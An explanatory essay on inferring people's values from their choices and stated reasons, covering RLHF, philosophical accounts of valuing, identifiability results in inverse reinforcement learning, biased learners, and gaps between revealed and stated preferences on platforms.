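# Inferring people's values from their choices and stated reasons: how estimates go wrong and how they can be checked

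## What it means to infer a person's values, and the ways it can go wrong

Value inference means trying to work out what a person cares about, and in what order, from what they do and say. Social scientists have long done this with questionnaires. Developers of AI systems now do it so that their software will act as people would wish, and organisers of public consultations do it to learn why people voted as they did. The result is an estimate that can misrepresent the person.

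Suppose a town asks its residents whether to subsidise rooftop solar panels, and one resident votes yes. She may care about the environment, want a smaller electricity bill, or both. She may also have a different reason, such as a brother-in-law who installs panels for a living. Her vote is the same in every case, but her motive will affect how she responds if the town later proposes a carbon levy that raises bills. She will probably support the levy if she voted yes for the environment, but probably not if she wanted to save money.

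Her vote is a choice. If she ranks a town with the subsidy above a town without it, that ranking is a preference. A value, such as thrift or privacy, is something a person treats as a standing reason for choosing or judging across many choices. A motivation is the reason a person states for a choice, such as her remark in the comment box that the panels will pay for themselves in eight years. Her value preferences are the order of importance in which she ranks a set of values. A value estimate is a conclusion that another person or a machine draws about that order.

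Software that learns from choices faces the same ambiguity. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, describe a healthcare assistant whose user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine, so the assistant could learn that the user prefers clear explanations or that the user prefers family doctors. The researchers tested language models on choices by invented users in which a value always appeared with a surface feature, such as formal language. They then separated the two, so that one option had the value and the other had the surface feature, and asked the models which option the user would take. Nine widely used models chose the option with the value 30 percent of the time on average, while chance would give 50 percent. Because the invented users have no actual values and their earlier choices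 support both answers equally, this figure measures which guess the models make by default, not how often they misjudge real people.

### Three steps, and the place of RLHF

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into three steps. Identification determines which values matter in a given context; for the subsidy, these might include the environment, thrift and fairness to tenants. Estimation determines how each person ranks those values. Aggregation combines the individual rankings into one for the group, which requires an ethical decision. A utilitarian rule picks the ranking closest to the majority, while an egalitarian rule picks the one that minimizes the distance to the person whose ranking is furthest from it.

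What follows is mainly about estimation, but a mistake in one step can affect the others. If the analysts left independence from the power company off their list, no method of ranking can put it first for a resident who cares about it most. Liscio and colleagues illustrate this with Amber, an imagined participant in a consultation on COVID-19 rules. Her estimated ranking differs noticeably from the group's. The list of values may lack what she cares about, or the software may have misinterpreted her behaviour. She may also dispute that she differs from the group, in which case the analysts should recheck the aggregation.

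Liscio and colleagues favor inferring values from both people's actions and the justifications they give for them. They argue that actions alone often leave the value implicit, and that people tend to give incomplete and hypothetical answers to questionnaires about values. One group of researchers has tried using both choices and written reasons, taken from a Dutch survey about energy policy.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it on GPT-3. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model,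 the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The reward model serves as a reward function, which gives each outcome a numerical score that stands for what someone wants. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as just one component of post-training today, alongside imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

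The rankings record which answer a contractor preferred but not why. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mainly the contractors and the researchers themselves. They did not equate those preferences with human values in any wider sense.

### Valuing and wanting

Whether preferences can stand in for values depends on what valuing is. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has given an influential answer. Valuing something, writes Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, normally involves four things:

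- a belief that the thing is valuable;
- a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on the context;
- a disposition to experience those emotions as merited;
- a disposition to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action when deliberating.

In an interview with the philosophy writer Richard Marshall, Scheffler said that this account rules out proposals that valuing is "simply a kind of desiring or believing".

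A person can desire something without valuing it. Suppose the resident wants the panels because her neighbours have them. Envy may decide her vote, yet she would be embarrassed to count it in the subsidy's favour, and she gives it no weight when she thinks the matter through. She may also value something without strongly desiring it, as when she counts the climate as a reason every time energy comes up but feels no particular longing on polling day. If valuing were only desiring, a good enough record of what she pursues would also be a record of her values. On Scheffler's account, an estimator must also look for considerations that come up in one decision after another, that she weighs against others, and whose neglect bothers her, and one vote shows almost none of this.

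Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, disputes Scheffler's first condition but keeps the other three. He gives the example of Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time but gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. Rafael watches matches in pubs, learns about the players, feels frustrated when Spain scores in the final and thinks his frustration is appropriate. He still says no when asked whether following football is worthwhile. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable.

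A defender of Scheffler can reply that Rafael must be at least disposed to believe that football is worthwhile. Kubala answers that the only evidence for such a disposition would be Rafael's emotions and conduct, so these would still explain why he counts as valuing football. Another reply is that Rafael values the buzz of the tournament and not football itself, which Kubala proposes to test by seeing whether he keeps watching once the tournament is over. The dispute matters for estimating values because an interviewer who asks Rafael to list what he considers worthwhile will miss football, though someone who follows him for a month will notice it.

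### What a person "actually holds"

Calling an estimate wrong assumes that the person actually holds some value that the estimate fails to match. Researchers have to choose a reference standard to score the estimate against, such as a questionnaire, an outside judge, or the person's own verdict. These standards rest on at least four ideas of what it means to hold a value.

One view is that people's values are the ones that govern their actions. The best reason to trust actions as evidence is that they require giving something up. A household that spends its savings on solar panels has given up something that a household praising them in a survey has not. But circumstances restrict what people can do, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, draws on the economist Amartya Sen to note that people also adapt their preferences to such constraints. A tenant whose landlord forbids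 solar panels won't install any even if she values them, and after some years she may stop wanting them.

A person's sincere word has a different claim to authority, because the resident knows things about her own reasons that no tally of votes contains. In a public consultation there is also a political argument for taking her word, since an analyst who attributes to her a value she denies takes away part of her say. Rafael is a difficult case because he sincerely calls football worthless but arranges his evenings around it.

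Stability over time appeals to researchers partly because they can test it without first deciding whether words or actions are better evidence of a person's values. It also fits the idea of a standing reason, since a consideration that matters a lot to someone on Monday and not at all on Tuesday is a poor guide to what she would want from a twenty-year policy. The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (2020) treats stability as part of valuing itself, which she describes as an attitude that grounds motivational and emotional dispositions lasting across time and circumstances. But Liscio and colleagues point out that a person might generally put freedom above safety and reverse the order during a pandemic. She acts on the new order, states it when asked, and would defend it on reflection. An estimator who averages her answers over the whole period may produce a ranking she never held.

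The remaining idea is reflective endorsement, which means accepting a value as one's own after considering it. Ashkinaze and colleagues use a version of it when they separate deep values from shallow preferences, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of what people "want to want". Its merit is that it lets people disown their habits and slips. Kubala mentions a viewer who regularly watches a trashy television show, believes it is a waste of time and keeps watching out of weakness of will. The show ranks high by the standards of action and stability, but the viewer, on reflection, would rank it near the bottom, and most people would want a helpful assistant to know about that considered view.

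However, people reflect under particular conditions, and someone has to choose them. Smith (1989) discusses a family of theories that analyse value in terms of what people would be disposed to favour under suitable conditions. What people would favour depends heavily on which conditions count as suitable. The resident may endorse one thing after an hour with an engineer's report on solar panels and something else after an hour with her neighbours.

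None of these ideas seems right for every purpose. A utility company forecasting demand for panels needs to know what residents will do. A council that claims to speak for residents should care more about what they say and would endorse. The choice also limits what a study can show. An estimate that matches a questionnaire well may or may not match people's conduct or considered judgement.

### Five sources of divergence

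Estimates come apart from the person for different reasons, and the resident's vote can illustrate each of them.

- Misread words: she writes that the scheme must be "sustainable", meaning that the town can afford to keep it going, and the software files her comment under environment.
- A wrong behavioural model, that is, a wrong assumption about how wants turn into actions: the software assumes that she weighed both options, when she ticked whichever box came first.
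- A stated reason that did not drive the choice: she writes about the climate, but the electricity bill decided it.
- The absence of a settled view: she had never thought about solar subsidies and answered so as to be cooperative.
- A view changed by the asking: the form mentions power cuts just before the question, and she votes with power cuts in mind.

Misunderstandings can arise when people answer a question or when researchers interpret the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider people who rate an AI system's answers for being "helpful". One rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may rate consistently from one day to the next, so repeating the question will not reveal these differences. The researcher has to find out what each rater took the word to mean.

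Behavioural models need a little mathematics. Machine-learning researchers most often use one known as Boltzmann rationality, which gives the probability that a person picks option $c$ as

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of the option, roughly how good the person expects it to be, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always takes the best option. The model allows for mistakes only as random noise around what the person really wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that human mistakes are systematic, since people respond to how a question frames the options and weigh losses more heavily than gains. If many residents tick the first box because it is first, anyone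 using this model to estimate their values will conclude that they like what the box offers.

Stated reasons are also uncertain evidence because people can give reasons for choices they never made. In experiments on choice blindness, some people don't notice that the experimenter has swapped their recorded choice for another, and they go on to explain the substituted choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some psychological theories deny that reasons usually cause actions. They reply that reasons can still justify actions, and that a system built to act on justified grounds can use them for that purpose. This seems fair, but it changes the question from what causes an action to what justifies it. A justification that the resident would stand behind is evidence of what she endorses, and it may not help explain why she voted as she did.

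When a person has no settled view, a better method cannot find one. Survey researchers call an answer given without such a view a non-attitude. A constructed preference is a less extreme case, in which the person forms a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the well-known finding that people choose differently when they read of a 90 percent survival rate than when they read of a 10 percent mortality rate, though the two are equivalent. They regard constructed preferences as weak evidence of what a person cares about and recommend improving the questions. They regard non-attitudes as no evidence and recommend discarding or discounting the answers. They also grant that many rating tasks, especially those where one answer is clearly better, probably do measure stable preferences. The doubtful cases are mostly unfamiliar and value-laden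 questions.

### Preferences in place of values

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human intentions or values, has mostly overlooked these distinctions. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four heavily cited papers on learning from human preferences and feedback, including Ouyang and colleagues'. They gathered 576 papers that cite these four and selected the 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Two team members assessed each of the 94 against a list of questions. By their count, 79 percent neither define nor describe values, and 82 percent use preferences as a stand-in. Ninety percent treat values as measurable, and 87 percent use utility maximisation, meaning they train or model a system to make a numerical score as high as possible. Only about one in eleven identifies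 the group of people whose values it concerns.

These percentages are rough because the two readers often disagreed. On whether a paper defines value, they agreed 75 percent of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.22. They agreed more often on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles (85.5 percent, with a kappa of 0.47). Smart and colleagues describe overall agreement as around 85 percent, but the simple average of the fifteen rates they list is about 70 percent.

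The sample also biases the result, because papers that cite the founding work on preference learning are likely to use preferences and, according to the audit, utility maximisation comes with RLHF. So the 82 and 87 percent figures describe one large branch of alignment research better than they describe the field. This objection applies less to the finding about missing definitions, and a separate review found a similar problem. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, searched a general database, analysed 172 papers and found definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow". Their finding is about definitions of alignment, not values, but it is hard to be precise about values when alignment is defined vaguely.

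The audit builds on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism of a view they call "preferentism", which they break into four theses. The first is that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and the second is that rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility. The third is that aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and the fourth is that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. Value estimates depend most directly on the first thesis, and two of the objections to it matter here.

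The first objection is that a preference carries too little information, because it ranks two options without giving the reasons for the ranking. Someone who knows only that the resident prefers the subsidy cannot tell how she would judge the carbon levy, but could make a fair guess after learning that she prefers the subsidy out of thrift. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a system without access to these will struggle to extend a person's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

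They also object that a single score assumes people can always trade one value against another. Their example is a person choosing between a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. They propose instead modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options separately under each value, weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then decides.

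The preferentist approach has had some success. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise it, call the assumption of preference maximisation "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics, and grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. But those tests judged the model by more preferences of the kind used to train it. They show that the method captures what raters choose, which the critics do not deny, but cannot settle whether it captures what raters value.

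To infer a person's values with the proposed three-stage model, an estimator must reason backwards from the final decision, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may carry too little information for this. They suggest drawing on language models, which seem to have learned from human text roughly how people use words such as "helpful" and "honest". That could help the estimator interpret the resident's words, but the estimator would still need evidence about her to tell whether she was motivated by thrift or by concern for the climate.

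## Theory: what behaviour alone can and cannot reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine-learning term for inferring what a person wanted from what she did. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, whereas IRL starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, liken it to revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring people's preferences from their choices. They also distinguish using IRL to find out what a person wants, which requires the inferred reward to match what she wants, from using it to train a robot on an expert's demonstrations, which only requires the robot to do the job.

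A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. A behavioural model specifies the policy that a person with reward function $R$ follows. Besides the Boltzmann model above, Skalse and Abate list two common ones. In the optimality model, people always take the best action. In the maximal causal entropy model, they trade off reward against randomness in their choices.

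Inferring rewards from choices can be easy once we assume a model of how a person chooses. Suppose a woman chooses cake over fruit on 88 evenings out of 100. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(88/12) \approx 2$, so cake is worth about 2 points more than fruit to her. Rewards of 2 and 0 fit her choices as well as rewards of 5 and 3, but this ambiguity is harmless because both pairs rank the desserts the same way.

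### A person as a planner and a reward

The calculation depends on having the right behavioural model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know the model and tries to infer it together with the reward. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. It contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's actual policy. They assume the observer knows all of $\pi$, so that lack of data isn't a limitation.

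Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$.

Suppose now that the woman takes cake every evening without exception. At least four accounts of her fit.

| Account | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | What would serve her tonight |
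|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Cake |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Either |
| Always wrong | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Fruit |
| Tempted | 0.4 | 1 | Adds 0.8 to cake when it is in sight, then takes the higher total | Fruit, with the cake out of sight |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the always-right, indifferent and always-wrong accounts degenerate because anyone can build them mechanically for any policy. The always-right account gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so when she misses a train or burns her hand on the oven, it implies that she wanted to. It looks like common sense here because many people do like cake. The tempted account is an ordinary story about weakness of will, in which she prefers fruit, but seeing cake raises its pull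 from 0.4 to 1.2, above fruit's 1.

Watching her for another year won't show which of these four accounts is right, because they all predict the same choices. An assistant that has to act anyway can't rule out doing badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour would make its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

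### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually keep the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule fails when inferring people's values from behaviour alone. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

Applying $p$ to $R$ in a compatible pair produces the policy and takes hardly any extra code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs need only a few lines on top of the policy, such as "return the policy and ignore the reward" or "score 1 if the action matches the policy", so they are about as short as any compatible pair can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds hardly any code, so whatever the right account of a person is, an account with the opposite reward is about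 as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible account has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The policy contains the prices they would pay but not how much of each price was a mistake, so an account that includes this information has to be longer.

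One weakness of this argument is that program length depends on the programming language. In a language where a single symbol stands for the sensible pair, that pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, a term with no settled definition. But the objection doesn't help the observer, because whoever designs such a language must already know which pair is right. Some people have proposed requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest to spread the complexity as evenly as required.

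Two reward functions can also both plausibly explain a choice when one is the exact negative of the other. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read her code to see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the names in the code meant what they seemed to mean. For a human Alice, someone would first have to work out what the patterns in her brain represent.

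### The assumptions people share

The theorem assumes nothing about the planner, so a planner that always picks the worst option is as eligible as one that makes ordinary human mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these. The theorem does not show that people lack preferences or that nobody can discover them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it "no reason for despair" and hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

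People must already make assumptions of this kind, since they constantly judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann don't list these assumptions, but the cake example suggests some. Nearly everyone assumes that other people care about something, which excludes the indifferent account. They also assume that people's actions usually serve their wants to some degree, which excludes the always-wrong account. But they allow for mistakes, especially when someone is hurried, misinformed or tempted. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, someone who fails to reach an attainable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

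Beyond this, people soon disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite experiments on the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So the shared assumptions are probably enough to rule out the absurd accounts of the woman and her cake, but they don't settle whether she likes cake best or gives in to temptation, and even people who knew all her habits could disagree about that.

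### Slightly wrong behavioural models

In practice, researchers pick a behavioural model that they know is only roughly right, so they need to know how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between an inferred reward function and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and near 0.5 if the rankings are roughly unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to an inferred reward function at a distance of almost 1 from the true one. This holds for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model.

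This can happen when someone barely prefers one option to the other. The Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ predicts cake on 50.5 percent of evenings if cake is worth 0.02 points more than fruit, and on 49.5 percent if fruit is worth 0.02 more. An error of one percentage point in the record therefore reverses the ranking. The mistake would do the woman very little harm, but the measure doesn't reflect this because it leaves out how strongly she cares. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that weaker guarantees might hold under other measures.

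The result about patience is harder to dismiss. The common models assume that people multiply a reward by a discount factor for each step they have to wait. At a factor of 0.90, 100 points one step from now are worth 90 now. A reward function could contain a hidden loan, where opening a certain door brings 1,000 points immediately and takes away 1,111 a step later. At 0.90 the two amounts cancel, so the loan doesn't affect any choice, and an algorithm that assumes 0.90 can't determine whether the person's reward function contains it. At 0.91 the loan is a net loss of about 11 points, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. If her true factor is 0.91, the algorithm may wrongly attribute to her a strong aversion to the door.

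Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor, or in the model's description of how actions lead to outcomes, can produce a distance of about 0.5. This matters because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. A wrong value for $\beta$, however, does not change the inferred ranking. Someone who assumes $\beta = 2$ for the woman who took cake on 88 evenings will infer a lead of 1 point instead of 2, but will still rank cake first.

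These are worst-case results, so a single problematic pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee for a model, even if no real person has either of them. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions may help, provided the set still contains the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found a worst case of their own but were more hopeful. When actions can vary continuously, as in steering, they can take any set of demonstrations and construct a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction puts the person's quirks on exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and they prove that under certain conditions the error has a limit:

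$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predicted choices $\tilde\pi$ are from the person's actual choices $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations she encounters. If $c$ is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the average divergence halves this limit, so a more accurate model of how she chooses leads to better estimates of her reward parameters.

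The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues explain it with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. But they give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. They also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on simulated players with various biases and then on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to set a spacecraft down on a pad. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers pooled the people's play into one policy. As they moved the assumed model towards that policy step by step, the inferred position of the pad approached the true position, which they knew because they had placed the pad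 themselves. But the players' goal was set by the game, and the algorithm had to find only one number. The test shows that IRL can allow for clumsy play, but not that it can find out what someone values.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between rewards. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by a hundred changes the numbers greatly without changing her preferences, and two sets of tiny rewards can be numerically close yet rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate add that in most real cases many reward functions fit the data equally well. The two papers seem to contradict each other on the discount factor, since Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the error that shrinks as the assumed factor approaches the true one. They differ because Hong and colleagues assume a single best fit, which excludes hidden loans from the start.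 IRL is therefore safest when only a few numbers are unknown. A council that wants to know how residents weigh cost against emissions is in a fairly good position. If it wants to know what residents care about in the first place, restricting the possibilities risks excluding the true answer.

### When a longer record does not help

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a person's choices may not reveal her values, however many we observe, even when she makes no mistakes. Suppose someone offered four desserts always picks the first. This is the best she can do if the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0), but also if all four desserts are worth the same, because then no choice is wrong. Both possibilities are still consistent with her choices after a thousand evenings, so any estimate of the rewards must be far off for at least one of them.

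Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly study people who are still learning what they like, such as a film-watcher who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who can assume only that the person's average loss from poor choices fades over time can learn her favourite, but has no guarantee of learning how she ranks the rest. A person who settles into Boltzmann behaviour reveals more, because she still sometimes chooses lesser options and chooses the better ones among them more often, which shows how she ranks them.

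A biased person can also produce an ordinary-looking record of choices. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly chooses among options, each with a fixed probability of success. She starts with a belief about each option's chance of success and updates it after every outcome. She chooses by Thompson sampling, which means she draws a random guess about each option from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess. The observer sees her choices but not their outcomes.

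The user may perceive outcomes wrongly. In the simplest version, she registers a real success as a success with probability $u$, and a real failure as a success with probability $v$. An option with true success rate $m$ then seems to her to succeed at the rate

$$um + v(1-m)$$

Suppose a café serves a good lunch on 60 percent of days and a canteen does so on 40 percent. Let $u = 1$ and $v = 0.5$, so that the user remembers every good lunch as good but also remembers half of the bad ones as good. She then remembers $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ of the café's lunches as good, and $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$ of the canteen's.

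Suppose a second user perceives everything correctly, in a town where the café really is good on 80 percent of days and the canteen on 70 percent. If the two users start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to choose the café on the first day. At either place, they are equally likely to register a good lunch, so their beliefs on the second day have the same distribution, and the same holds for every later day. Their records therefore have the same distribution at any length. An observer who began by thinking the two users equally likely will still think so after ten years of lunches, and any method of telling them apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. In simulations of up to 800 rounds by Biechy and colleagues, standard classifiers did no better than chance, as expected from the proof.

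How much harm the confusion does depends on the distortion. The gap the user perceives between the two places is $u - v$ times the real gap. In the lunch example it shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, but the café stays ahead, so an observer who only wants to know which place is better for her won't be misled. With $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$, however, the perceived rates are 0.5 for the café and 0.6 for the canteen, so she will come to favour the worse place, and an assistant that relies on her habits will keep sending her there.

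The proof holds only if the observer does not see the outcomes. Someone who knew from an independent source that the café is good on only 60 percent of days could rule out the second user. In the simulations, an observer who saw the outcomes learned which user was which. Many recommender systems lack this evidence because they log what people choose but not what they got out of it.

### Exposing a bias by intervening

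An observer who can change what happens to the user may learn more than one who only watches. Biechy and colleagues prove this for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In their model, the more confident the user is in an option, the less likely she is to register its failures. She can get stuck with a poor option permanently, because each failure she misses makes her more confident and so more likely to miss the next.

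Their test makes the option fail several times in a row. Suppose a user's belief in the option is as strong as if she had seen it succeed five times and fail once, so she estimates its success rate at 5/6, or 83 percent. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate falls to 5/22, or 23 percent, and she switches to another option. A user whose bias makes her count every failure as a success now estimates 21/22, or 95 percent, and keeps choosing it. In simulations starting from this belief, 16 forced rounds separated the two kinds of user well. A gentler version, which leaves users free to choose and makes the option fail only when they pick it, took 27 rounds.

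The simulated bias was extreme. With the settings used in that comparison, the biased user at first noticed only about one failure in 3,600. Biechy and colleagues report that weaker biases are harder to detect, and that 600 rounds were not enough under some settings.

The same test can fail to detect a fixed distortion. Take a user with $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0$, who overlooks half of all good lunches but never mistakes a bad one for a good one. She behaves like an unbiased user in a town where the café is good on 30 percent of days and the canteen on 20 percent. If an experimenter spoils their lunches, both users register a bad lunch every time, so the observer cannot tell them apart. Spoiled lunches do distinguish the users in the earlier example with $v = 0.5$, because the biased user remembers half of them as good and the unbiased user remembers none as good. Biechy and colleagues note that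 the equivalence breaks whenever $v$ is above zero, but they do not calculate how quickly an observer could tell the two users apart. They study only forced failures. Forced successes should distinguish the users when $v = 0$, since the biased user would overlook half of them.

Nobody could run such a test on real users as it stands. Biechy and colleagues call even 16 rounds "far too disruptive" and expect frustrated people to lose trust or leave. Even unbiased users face an average of 16.1 forced failures in the stricter version and 9.6 in the gentler one. The test also only detects a bias and does not correct it. Biechy and colleagues would prohibit fabricated outcomes and allow tests only with consent, at low stakes and with counter-evidence that the person can verify.

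Even a successful test depends on the assumptions behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the person's full policy, including how they would respond to every intervention, and still can't determine the reward. Biechy and colleagues get further by allowing only two kinds of user. Outside their model, someone who returns to a café after 16 bad lunches may be biased or may go there for the company. Their proof that watching alone fails covers only fixed distortions, so they leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias that way.

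### What sincere statements add

Asking people what they prefer usually takes less effort than inferring it from their behaviour. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, consider two possible worlds that would produce the same archive about a person, but in which she prefers different actions. Any procedure that uses only the archive must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive is. They add that a direct and reliable declaration of her preference can distinguish the two worlds.

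A woman who takes cake every evening may be choosing what she wants or giving in to temptation, and watching her for more evenings can't show which. If she says "I wish you wouldn't put it in front of me", that favours temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, because speaking is also behaviour. A planner could make her say the opposite of what she wants, just as it could make her eat cake she doesn't want. Her words help only an observer who assumes that people mostly mean what they say and know what they want. That is another normative assumption, though most people already make it.

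How much her words help an observer depends on how differently tempted people and people who simply like cake best talk. Suppose the observer thinks she is equally likely to be either. If 90 percent of tempted people would say they'd rather have fruit, and 20 percent of cake-lovers would say so out of politeness or guilt, then hearing her say it raises the probability that she is tempted to $0.9/(0.9+0.2)$, or about 82 percent. If cake-lovers say it just as often as tempted people do, because it is the expected thing to say, the probability stays at 50 percent. Experiments on whether people's stated reasons explain their choices are needed to tell which case is closer to the truth.

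## Platform records: what people click compared with what they say they want

Social media companies have the same difficulty as the observer of the woman and her cake, on a much larger scale. They choose what to show each user by using algorithms to predict what she will click, share or watch. People's revealed preferences are the ones their behaviour suggests, and their stated preferences are the ones they report when asked. On social media the two often differ.

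### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes tasks whose goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so someone has to infer the state from behaviour, or "invert" the behaviour. When engineers treat such a task as plain prediction, their algorithm may predict behaviour very well, but they are only hoping that it has found people's preferences.

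Their example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It never runs out of milk, and it orders samples of unfamiliar foods that she turns out to like. But she can't resist Doritos when they are in front of her, so she used to buy only a few small bags. The pantry replaces these with large bags, then with more large bags, and she eats far more Doritos than she wants to.

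Better prediction can make this worse. Suppose a crude pantry predicts a 30 percent chance that she would finish a large bag, while a better one correctly predicts 95 percent. If both order anything that will probably be eaten, the crude pantry leaves her small bags alone and the better one buys large ones. Every bag she finishes then confirms the prediction, so an engineer who checks only its accuracy will see nothing wrong. Both pantries also ignore that she chose the small bags herself, in a shop, when she wasn't yet tempted, which suggests she doesn't want the large ones.

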